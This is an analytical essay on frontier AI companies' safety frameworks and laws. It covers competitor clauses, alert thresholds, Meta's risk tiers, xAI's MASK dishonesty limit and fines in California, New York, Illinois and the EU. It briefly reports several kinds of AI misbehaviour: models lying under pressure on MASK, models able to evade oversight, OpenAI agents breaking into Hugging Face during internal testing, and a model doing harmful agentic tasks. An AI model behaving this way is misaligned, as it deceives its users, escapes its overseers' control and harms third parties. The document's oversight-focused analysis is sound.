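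Under the footnote, a careless rival could release Anthropic from its duty. Anthropic has since reversed the default, and now has a duty to delay a highly capable model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research, only when its rivals are in certain situations. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
| --- | --- |
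| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
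| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If one rival is close behind and careless, Anthropic doesn't have to delay. This may well be the usual situation. For example, if Anthropic has four relevant rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, all four will be demonstrably safe only 41% of the time.

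If OpenAI doesn't know what a rival has done, its limits stay in place, because it needs firm evidence before it can loosen them. Anthropic needs firm evidence before it has a duty to delay, so the same uncertainty leaves its leaders free to decide. Anthropic says it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

The rule for a company in the lead also depends on the meaning of "soon", which Anthropic doesn't define. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones, but the leading American companies are often closer together than that. Anthropic will almost never have a lead that obliges it to wait if "soon" means within six months, but the rule could matter quite often if it means within a month. Since declaring that its threshold for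 automated research had been met, Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether any of these situations applies.

Meta's framework includes a comparison with rivals in one of its thresholds. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) quotes version 1.1, which classifies a model as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a potentially catastrophic scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk enough in the planned release. A model that only matches what a rival's public model can already do arguably doesn't uniquely enable anything. On that reading, a rival's release could move one of Meta's models out of the Critical category without Meta invoking an exception.

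### The argument for following rivals

Anthropic's stated reason for these rules is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers held back, but each has reason not to do so alone. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moves, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

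Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards partly to solve collective action problems. InfoCom reports that OpenAI thinks common standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without penalizing those that take more precautions.

The argument depends on how much one developer's pause would increase the risk from the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 34%. If one developer stops and the others don't change, it falls to 27%. For the pause not to reduce the overall risk, it would have to raise each of the other three developers' chances from 10% to about 13%.

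Now suppose the developer that stops was much more careful than the others, with only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping reduces the total chance by only about 1.5 percentage points, and that gain disappears if the others' chances rise from 10% to 10.6%. So Anthropic's argument is fairly strong if Anthropic is much safer than its rivals and weak if it is only slightly safer. Leaders are poorly placed to judge how much safer their own company is.

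The pause might also make the other companies safer if, as Mowshowitz believes, Anthropic induces them to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. Nobody has good evidence on the size of either effect.

The argument that pausing lets the least careful developer set the pace also applies much better to long pauses than to short ones. A company three months ahead of its rivals can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. Anthropic's rule for a company in the lead reflects this, because under it Anthropic would use its lead for safety work and could resume development once the lead is gone.

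### When a rival's release changes the best level of access

Marginal-risk reasoning goes further than the collective action argument because it implies that a rival's release can change the level of access that is best for the public, which is θ in the standard model. Whether θ changes, and in which direction, depends on how the harms from different AI models combine. The calculations here are inferences from the standard model.

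To misuse AI, an attacker needs only one helpful model. Suppose the public would want a company to set access to its model at 0.3, but a rival has released an equally capable model at 0.4. Raising access to 0.4 gives attackers almost nothing they don't already have and gives legitimate users more choice, so the best level for the public rises to about 0.4. It doesn't rise further, because access above 0.4 would give attackers something new.

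This assumes that attackers can switch easily and that the rival's model stays available. If the rival fixes its safeguards a month later, the best level goes back to 0.3. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. A rival's weak safeguards may be avoidable if customers, governments or other developers could persuade the rival to improve them.

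Loss of control is different, because a rival's runaway model doesn't make anyone else's model safer. In the example with four developers at 10% each, the fourth adds about 7 percentage points to the total chance of catastrophe, compared with 10 if it were the only developer. Its contribution is only about a quarter smaller, even though the other three are already very dangerous.

Sometimes a rival's release should make a company more careful. Attackers using several companies' models might overwhelm the same small group of defenders, in which case harm depends on total access across companies. In the earlier formula, harm grows with the square of access. If the total access that is best for the public is 0.3 and a rival has already released at 0.2, the other companies can together add only 0.1 before exceeding it.

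The argument that "someone else has already released this" is reasonable for some kinds of misuse and weak for most others. OpenAI requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk, which would rule out the weak cases if the company applied it honestly. Anthropic's rule has no such condition. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, its Risk Report must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's assessment, what benefits the company expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A company could do all this and still use the argument for a risk to which it doesn't apply.

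### An example with two companies

One objection to competitor clauses is that leaders judge for themselves whether the condition holds. Ayobami criticizes Anthropic's footnote for this reason, though he calls the company's stance understandable given the competition. He thinks companies should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards because of a rival, and that such clauses make safety decisions "reactive and strategic".

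A second problem is that each departure from a limit makes the next one easier. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that tests have classed as dangerous, so both face a cap of 0.3. Both companies' leaders have a bias of 0.2, and θ is the same for both models. A's departure cost, K, is 0.16, the minimum under the 4b² rule, while B's is only 0.04. On its own, A would exceed the cap only if θ was above 0.5, and B only if θ was above 0.3.

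A competitor clause in each framework would remove either company's penalty for departing once the other has departed. When θ is 0.4, both leaderships would like access of 0.6, and staying at 0.3 means a loss of 0.09 for each. That loss is larger than B's penalty, so B releases at 0.6. It is smaller than A's penalty, so A would have complied without the clause, but B's departure removes that penalty and A also releases at 0.6.

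If the harms from the two models are separate, the public loses 0.01 from a company that complies and 0.04 from one that departs. The total is 0.05 if A complies and 0.08 if it departs as B does. The table shows the effect on A for all dangerous models, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

| What A does | A departs when θ exceeds | Public's average loss from A's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
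| Ignores B | 0.5 | 0.019 |
| Follows B whenever B departs | 0.3 | 0.029 |
| Wrongly believes that B has departed | 0.1 | 0.040 |

With the clause, A's limit is only as strong as B's. Raising A's departure cost from 0.16 to 1 would change nothing for these models, because A incurs that cost only if it departs first. If more companies had such clauses, the weakest limit among them would apply to them all.

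The last row of the table matters because companies know little about each other. Suppose θ is 0.25. Each leadership then loses about 0.02 by complying, which is less than even B's departure cost, so neither wants to depart first. But if each thinks the other has departed, both will depart, making both beliefs true.

Such a mistake could happen without anyone lying. Ayobami points out that companies define their thresholds differently, so one company may pause a model while another releases a very similar one as safe. The first company would then think the second had released a dangerous model without safeguards, while the second would see nothing unusual in the release. OpenAI says that when it paused its own training, it didn't know what standards its rivals applied, so it might struggle to confirm a rival's lapse as rigorously as its clause requires.

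However, a promise by A to follow any departure by B can keep both companies in compliance, because B then gains less by departing. Suppose that B would gain 0.09 by departing at θ = 0.4, and that 0.06 of this would come from customers it took from A. If A would match B's release immediately, B would gain only 0.03, which is less than its departure cost of 0.04, so it would comply. Similarly, a shop that promises to match any price gives its competitors less reason to cut theirs.

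But this works only if the promise is quick and definite. Anthropic wrote only that it "might" lower its safeguards, and OpenAI writes that it "could" and must investigate first. B may also have lowered its safeguards for another reason, such as wrongly thinking its model was safe. A's threat then doesn't deter B, and carrying it out adds a second dangerous release. For misuse, A would add little harm by following, but its clause could still do damage if B expects less criticism because A will follow.

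### What would make such a clause sound

The theory suggests four features, which would deal with misjudged triggers, secrecy, a downward spiral and exceptions that never end.

| Clause | Outside judge | Public notice | Floor on safeguards | Return date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2025 footnote | None, though the board had to approve | Yes, before the change took effect | None | None |
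| OpenAI's 2025 clause | None | Yes, with no deadline | More protective than the rival | None |
| OpenAI's review of baseline risk | None | None specific to rivals | None set by rivals' safeguards | None |
| Anthropic's current appendix | None | None specified | None in the appendix | None |
| Anthropic's marginal-risk rule | Partly, since the Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role | Yes, in the Risk Report | None in the rule | None, but a new report is due every three to six months |

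An outside judge is the most important of these, because in the example a mistaken belief is enough to remove both limits. The judge would need access to several companies, and METR, which has had access to Anthropic and now has an agreement with OpenAI, is close to having it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for such evaluators on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. An evaluator with this access could tell each company whether the other's safeguards were comparable without revealing how they worked. METR has agreed to do much less than that for OpenAI, and it would need similar access to the other leading developers.

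According to Mathur, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases, and even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable. If one regulator could stop every relevant developer, companies would have much less need for competitor clauses.

Public notice works best if a company gives it before loosening its requirements. A month's warning would give the rival accused of weak safeguards time to show that they are adequate or to improve them, and then neither company would have to loosen anything. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment but doesn't say when. However, a notice might reveal to attackers whose models are badly protected, so a company might have to give the details to a government privately.

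OpenAI's floor keeps two companies from repeatedly citing each other to loosen their limits. Suppose B releases at 0.6 and A responds under a clause like OpenAI's. A has to stay more protective than B, so it stops just short of 0.6. B can't then cite A to justify a looser limit, because A is still stricter. Without the floor, A could go to 0.7, B could cite A and go to 0.8, and so on up to full release.

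However, this floor drops whenever a less careful developer appears. A fixed minimum would prevent that. Anthropic set one by promising not to weaken its ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do. OpenAI's competitor clause has no comparable minimum.

A return date would make the limit tighten again unless somebody renewed the exception. In the earlier example, a company spread the 0.16 loss from a rewrite over four releases. If the exception expired after one release, the company would bear the full 0.16 each time, which is enough under the 4b² rule. At each renewal, the company could also no longer cite a rival's weak safeguards if the rival had fixed them. Anthropic comes closest to this, because it has to repeat its comparison with competitors in each Risk Report that relies on marginal risk. But under its rule for a company in the lead, its duty to delay ends as soon as it no longer believes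 its lead is significant, and it doesn't have to make up the missing safety work afterwards.

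## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The importance of a competitor clause depends on the limit it loosens, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI define their limits differently. Google DeepMind ties safeguards to dangerous abilities and sets warning thresholds slightly below them. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and asks how much a model would contribute to one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set maximum scores on two tests but removed those limits in June 2026. The latest versions appear to be Meta's of 8 April 2026, Google DeepMind's of 17 April and xAI's of 30 June.

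### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a way the company has foreseen. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each, roughly following RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's "2+" level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's second level.

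| Area | A model reaches the level if it | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
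| Accelerating AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind's recommended security levels leave the company discretion. It can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also set the recommendation aside if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. If that judgment proved wrong, the company could not take the weights back.

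In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Reaching this level triggers only a periodic risk assessment, and Google DeepMind adds safeguards if the assessment finds the risk unacceptable.

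Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. If a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case, and the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before release.

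Google DeepMind doesn't name this body or describe its members, while Anthropic and OpenAI at least identify who decides. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google DeepMind's body answers to the people who want the release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the update as an improvement but calls its new governance section thin.

For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only for releases outside the company. It could let its staff use a model with critical hacking ability without those safeguards, unless the model had also reached a level that covers risky internal use. This gap could matter, because OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

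### Alert thresholds as a margin

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, with the stated purpose of catching models that might reach that level before the next assessment. The margin also helps when the tests are noisy, as the invented example below shows.

Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 70 on some test, and a model's score varies randomly around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the alert threshold is also 70, a model exactly at the critical level will score too low to trigger the alert half the time.

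| Alert threshold | Chance of missing a model whose true ability is 70 | Chance of a false alarm for a model whose true ability is 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 50% | 2% |
| 66 | 21% | 12% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% |

The right margin depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the company should raise the alarm whenever the chance that the model has reached the level is above 20%. If every ability near the level is equally likely beforehand, the chance reaches 20% at a score of about 66. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the company should raise the alarm at a 5% chance, or a score of about 62. Doubling the test's error doubles the margin.

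The margin also has to cover progress between tests. If models improve by 2 points a month and Google DeepMind assesses them every three months, a model at 64 today could reach 70 before the next test. The alert should then be 6 points lower, at about 60 instead of 66. More frequent testing would make a smaller margin safe, and Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress speeds up.

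After an alert, Google DeepMind must analyze how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards, but the alert itself doesn't restrict access. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development. But unlike version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the framework doesn't require the company to treat the model as dangerous while the analysis is unfinished.

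Google DeepMind's response plan may also consist of moving the alert, if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Suppose a model scores 62 and the company raises the alert from 60 to 66. The chance of missing a model at the critical level rises from 2% to 21%. If closer study showed that the test exaggerates what models can do, the critical level corresponds to a higher score and the margin may be as wide as before. Otherwise, the company has given up most of its protection against error only because a model triggered the alert. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if Google DeepMind published the scores for both the alert and the critical level, and its reasons for changing them.

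Google DeepMind applied the framework to Gemini 3 Pro and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, two months after version 3.0 of the framework. The assessment covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). Outsiders can check a separate report like this one, which many releases lack. But because the release went ahead, we can't tell from it whether the framework would have stopped a model that Google's leaders wanted to sell.

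Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also doesn't commit the company to publishing such reports. The company aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk that safeguards don't address, and may consider telling other organizations. Unless the law requires these reports, the company could stop publishing them without changing its framework.

### Meta's outcomes

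Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in version 2, lists eight catastrophic outcomes. Three involve cyberattacks and fraud, and three involve chemical or biological weapons. The other two concern loss of control, where people can no longer evaluate an AI system before deployment or monitor it afterwards. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more routes, called threat scenarios, and rates a model by how much it would contribute to them without safeguards.

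| Level | A model reaches it if | What Meta may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | It couldn't substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to one | Release it once tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to one, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate this in the planned release | Release it on the same condition as High, and develop it further only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

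Meta's promise about development used to be firmer. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached Critical and it couldn't mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Version 2 drops those words and contains two rules for continuing to develop a Critical model. The summary table requires only that risks be within acceptable levels, while the explanation below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Leaders who wanted to continue could rely on the looser rule.

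Meta's security rule is also weaker for models at its highest risk level. The company commits to access controls and security protections that prevent theft of a High model's weights, but for a Critical model it promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". If leaders are most biased about the most dangerous models, this qualification gives them discretion where their judgment is least reliable.

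Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, apply these rules. They rate each model based on tests run without safeguards. The framework allows either of them to approve a release in one passage but requires the Chief AI Officer's approval in another. The board oversees compliance in general but has no specified role in releases.

### Does "uniquely" empty the top level?

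In version 1.1, the top level covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release could arguably take one of Meta's models out of it. The number of models covered depends on what they are compared with. Suppose five developers reach the same dangerous ability, three months apart. If "uniquely" means that no rival's model can do the same, only the first model qualifies, and only for three months. A developer with an equal chance of being first would face the limit one time in five, and a company that usually trails its rivals would rarely face it. If the comparison is with a world without AI models, all five qualify.

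Version 2 of Meta's framework settles part of this. It includes an outcome only if people couldn't already bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release doesn't take an outcome off the list. A model reaches High if it would substantially contribute to a scenario, even if a rival's model would help just as much.

The word "uniquely" still matters for development. If Meta can't make a model safe enough to release and the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, it is Critical, and Meta must also limit further development. If a rival's model could do the same, Meta's model may be only High, in which case Meta still can't release it but can keep improving it. Meta therefore has to restrain development in fewer cases, but a model can also reach Critical if developing it further is dangerous, whatever rivals have done.

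### Meta's test scores and Muse Spark

Meta also gives some numbers, and its cybersecurity trigger is one of the stricter clauses in any of these frameworks. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't go ahead with that deployment until the company has completed harder tests. If every challenge is equally difficult and the attempts are independent, a model reaches 75% with only a 13% chance of success per attempt, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. The trigger is therefore sensitive, and unlike Google DeepMind's alert, it blocks the release while the company investigates.

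The biology example is more lenient. Meta would accept a model that refuses dangerous requests or answers them safely at least 80% of the time in testing, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get past its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models.

Meta released its model Muse Spark under this framework on 8 April 2026, the same day it published the framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced both, and a Safety & Preparedness Report on the model. Meta reported strong safeguards in every category it measured and concluded that the model wasn't autonomous enough to pose a loss-of-control risk. According to Fortune (2026), Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one benchmark related to bioweapons.

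If that benchmark resembles the one in Meta's example, the model cleared the 80% minimum easily. That is good news about Muse Spark but weak evidence about the framework, because Meta already had the model when it finished the limits and could have known that it would pass. Outsiders will learn more from a later model, which Meta will have to judge by rules it wrote beforehand. Meta's reports should help. It promises one for each frontier release, with results, reasons for the decision and explanations of any redactions where possible.

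### xAI's two numbers

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, although it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. xAI (2025) then issued a Risk Management Framework on 20 August. By December, when xAI (2025) revised it, the framework contained two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
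- it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

These limits are the closest thing in the frameworks to a cap that outsiders could check. MASK is public, so anyone with access to a model could run it and compare the result with xAI's limit. For biology and chemistry, xAI uses its own questions, developed with SecureBio, so outsiders couldn't check that limit the same way.

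xAI exceeded its MASK limit almost immediately. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, nearly 22 points over the limit, but xAI released the model anyway. Chance can't explain the excess, because even a test with only 100 questions would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit was about a week old and that xAI didn't directly acknowledge exceeding it.

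xAI explained that it had built the model for programming and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the score raised no serious concerns. That may be true. But the same document says that people can use it as a general-purpose chat model, and the limit had no exception for coding models. In the terms of the standard model, xAI's departure cost was a short paragraph in a model card and some criticism online.

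The later scores are harder to compare.

| Model | Dishonesty on MASK | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 43% | xAI had not yet published the limit |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% | xAI released it over the limit |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 47% with step-by-step reasoning, 63% without | The result depends on a setting |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 27% | xAI used a modified test, and tested one of two modes |

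The Grok 4 Fast figures come from Microsoft's customer page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The model meets or misses xAI's limit depending on whether the user turns reasoning on, and xAI didn't specify which setting counts.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports much better honesty but doesn't explain how xAI changed the test. xAI also gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK requires instructions that interfere with those copies. The December limit was still in force, so xAI released that mode without showing that it met the condition.

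Changing a test can improve it. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", which suggests that xAI thought the original had faults. xAI also corrected its MASK figures five days after first publishing them, as its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows, though the limit no longer existed by then.

xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June. The new text covers more risks, adds manipulation and borrows much of its structure from the EU's Code of Practice. xAI now promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable", after allowing for a margin of security. It doesn't state the size of the margin, define the risk tiers it mentions or identify who makes the determination. Neither number survives, and xAI gives no reason for removing them.

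### What a number gains and loses

The MASK limit failed, but it did let everyone see that xAI had exceeded it, because the company had published both the limit and the score. If OpenAI released a model whose safeguards didn't "sufficiently minimize" a risk, outsiders would have much more trouble proving it. Companies that publish numerical limits are therefore easier to criticize than vaguer ones, which may discourage them from publishing any. For that reason, critics should probably be harsher on xAI for removing the limit than for having set one it broke.

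However, a numerical limit is useful only if the test measures something dangerous, and a model can meet every limit and still be dangerous in ways the limits don't cover. According to the critical post, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. Grok 4.20 also carried out harmful tasks in 30% of cases on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use tools to commit fraud, cybercrime or harassment, but no limit covered that score.

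The developer also sets the limit. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so a limit of 50% allowed the model that xAI was already selling. That limit might still have been sensible, but xAI didn't publish an argument that a model that lies 49% of the time is acceptably safe.

Choosing the test gives the developer still more discretion. Suppose a company has five reasonable tests with independent results, and its model has a 30% chance of passing each one. If the company can run all five before deciding which one counts, rather than naming one in advance, the chance of passing rises from 30% to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Letting leadership decide which threshold applies creates the same problem. xAI's December framework allowed the company to revise its list of benchmarks periodically, and the MASK limit applied to whatever version of MASK the company used.

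Training can also make a test less informative. A model trained on the questions, or on very similar ones, will score better without necessarily behaving better elsewhere. Meta reduces this problem by withholding some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models. Outsiders could also choose the questions and draw new ones for each release.

Developers need to replace bad tests, but they could report results on both the old and new versions for at least one release, and apply the stricter result until someone outside the company has approved the change. Reporting both results for Grok 4.20 would have shown how much of the fall from 43% to 27% came from a more honest model and how much from a different test.

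### The three frameworks against the five tests

Meta has the firmest release limit of the three on paper. It cannot release a model rated High until the safeguards work, and a model's hacking ability can trigger that rule automatically. The limit is weakened because the same two executives rate the model, judge its safeguards and draft changes to the rules. Google DeepMind has the best system for noticing danger early, but it doesn't name the people who decide how to respond. xAI's limits were once the clearest of the three and are now the vaguest.

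In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place in its safety ranking, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The ranking covers much more than safety frameworks, so it is only weak evidence of how the companies' frameworks compare.

None of the three companies requires an outsider's consent for a release. In the standard model, what holds leaders to their limits is then mainly what they would lose by departing from them. That loss is probably largest at Meta, which has promised to publish its test results and reasoning with each frontier release. But publication did little to restrain xAI in August 2025, and Meta hasn't yet had to publish a result that broke its own rule.

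| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in force | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Version 2, 8 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Is there a real cap? | Yes, on outside releases at a critical level without an accepted safety case | Yes, on releases of High and Critical models without tested safeguards | No specific one since June 2026 |
| Is it tighter where the bias is larger? | Partly; recommended security rises, but the company can accept less | Partly; Critical limits development too, but in looser words | No tiers defined |
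| Who judges? | An unnamed internal body | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |
| What does departure cost? | Little; it can move an alert or call weaker security adequate | Some; it has promised a public report for each frontier release | Very little, judging by Grok Code Fast 1 |
| Who can rewrite it? | The company, after review by unnamed governance bodies | The company; the Director is responsible for updates, under the Chief AI Officer | The company, with no approval procedure stated |
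| Release examined | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 |

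## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI needed nobody's permission to remove its two numerical limits in June 2026, but it may have had to publish a reason. Its new text gives none, so xAI could be fined up to $1 million if it relies on that text to comply with the law and didn't explain the change elsewhere.

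Laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union work in roughly the same way. The developer writes and publishes a framework, and the government can penalize the developer for breaking it.

### What the laws require

SB 53 applies in full to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The framework only has to describe the company's approach, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

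The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Employees who work on these risks may take concerns to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

California sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than some companies do. Under its law, a risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

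The definition also excludes information that people could get from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model's dangerous answers fall outside the law because a rival's model already gives them. This is stricter than the marginal-risk reasoning in the companies' own documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its current text copies most of California's wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects, but it has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules to implement the act and can add reporting requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the regulator may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity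 (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Illinois added a yearly audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit and framework duties begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard because developers operate their models across the country.

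The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) covers safety and security in a separate chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must create, implement and update a framework meant to keep the systemic risks from their models acceptable. The code requires a "high-level description" of the company's processes and measures (quoted in METR, 2025). Providers that don't sign can show compliance with the Act in another way.

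| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audits in January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Changing the framework | New text and justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Signatories follow the code's updating process |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | The European Commission can evaluate models |
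| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

The 30-day rule lets a company loosen a limit first and explain the change afterwards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's own policy required the company to publish changes before they took effect.

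The European Commission has the strongest powers. Its 2026 implementing regulation covers how it gets access to models, including their source code, and appoints independent experts to evaluate them. The Future of Life Institute lists model recalls among the actions open to the Commission since August 2026. The three state laws give officials no power to stop a release because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners.

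### Fines as a departure cost

In the standard model, the fine is part of K, the cost to leadership of getting past a limit. The table compares the fine with the earlier rough estimate that a one-month release delay would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion in revenue.

| Law | Largest fine for one violation by Anthropic | Share of annualized revenue, October 2026 | Release delay that would cost as much |
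| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | $1 million | 0.001% | About an hour |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.004% | About three hours |
| EU, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 0.17% | About five days |
| EU, based on the first nine months of 2026 | $1.0 billion | 1.2% | About five weeks |

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so for a fast-growing company it lags behind what the company stands to gain.

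If complying with a limit causes a month's delay, California would need to prove about 800 violations before the fines exceeded the cost of the delay. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so it isn't clear whether a month of non-compliance is one violation or thirty. Leaders will also discount any fine by the chance of avoiding it. If the chance of a penalty is one in four, the $1.0 billion European fine has the same expected cost as about nine days' delay.

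A California Legislature analysis records a cut in SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. These cuts probably mattered less than they seem to, since even $10 million is only about what nine hours of delay would cost a developer.

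Losing the audits probably mattered more. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, which gave an auditing industry time to develop, according to a California Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also dropped audits, along with protections for whistleblowers. Audits make breaches more likely to come to light, which can hurt a developer much more than the fine. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion when it announced its pause in November 2026, so a fall of just 0.1% in its value would cost shareholders $1.3 billion, more than any fine in the table. The state laws may therefore deter developers mainly through the risk that a court will find they broke their own commitments.

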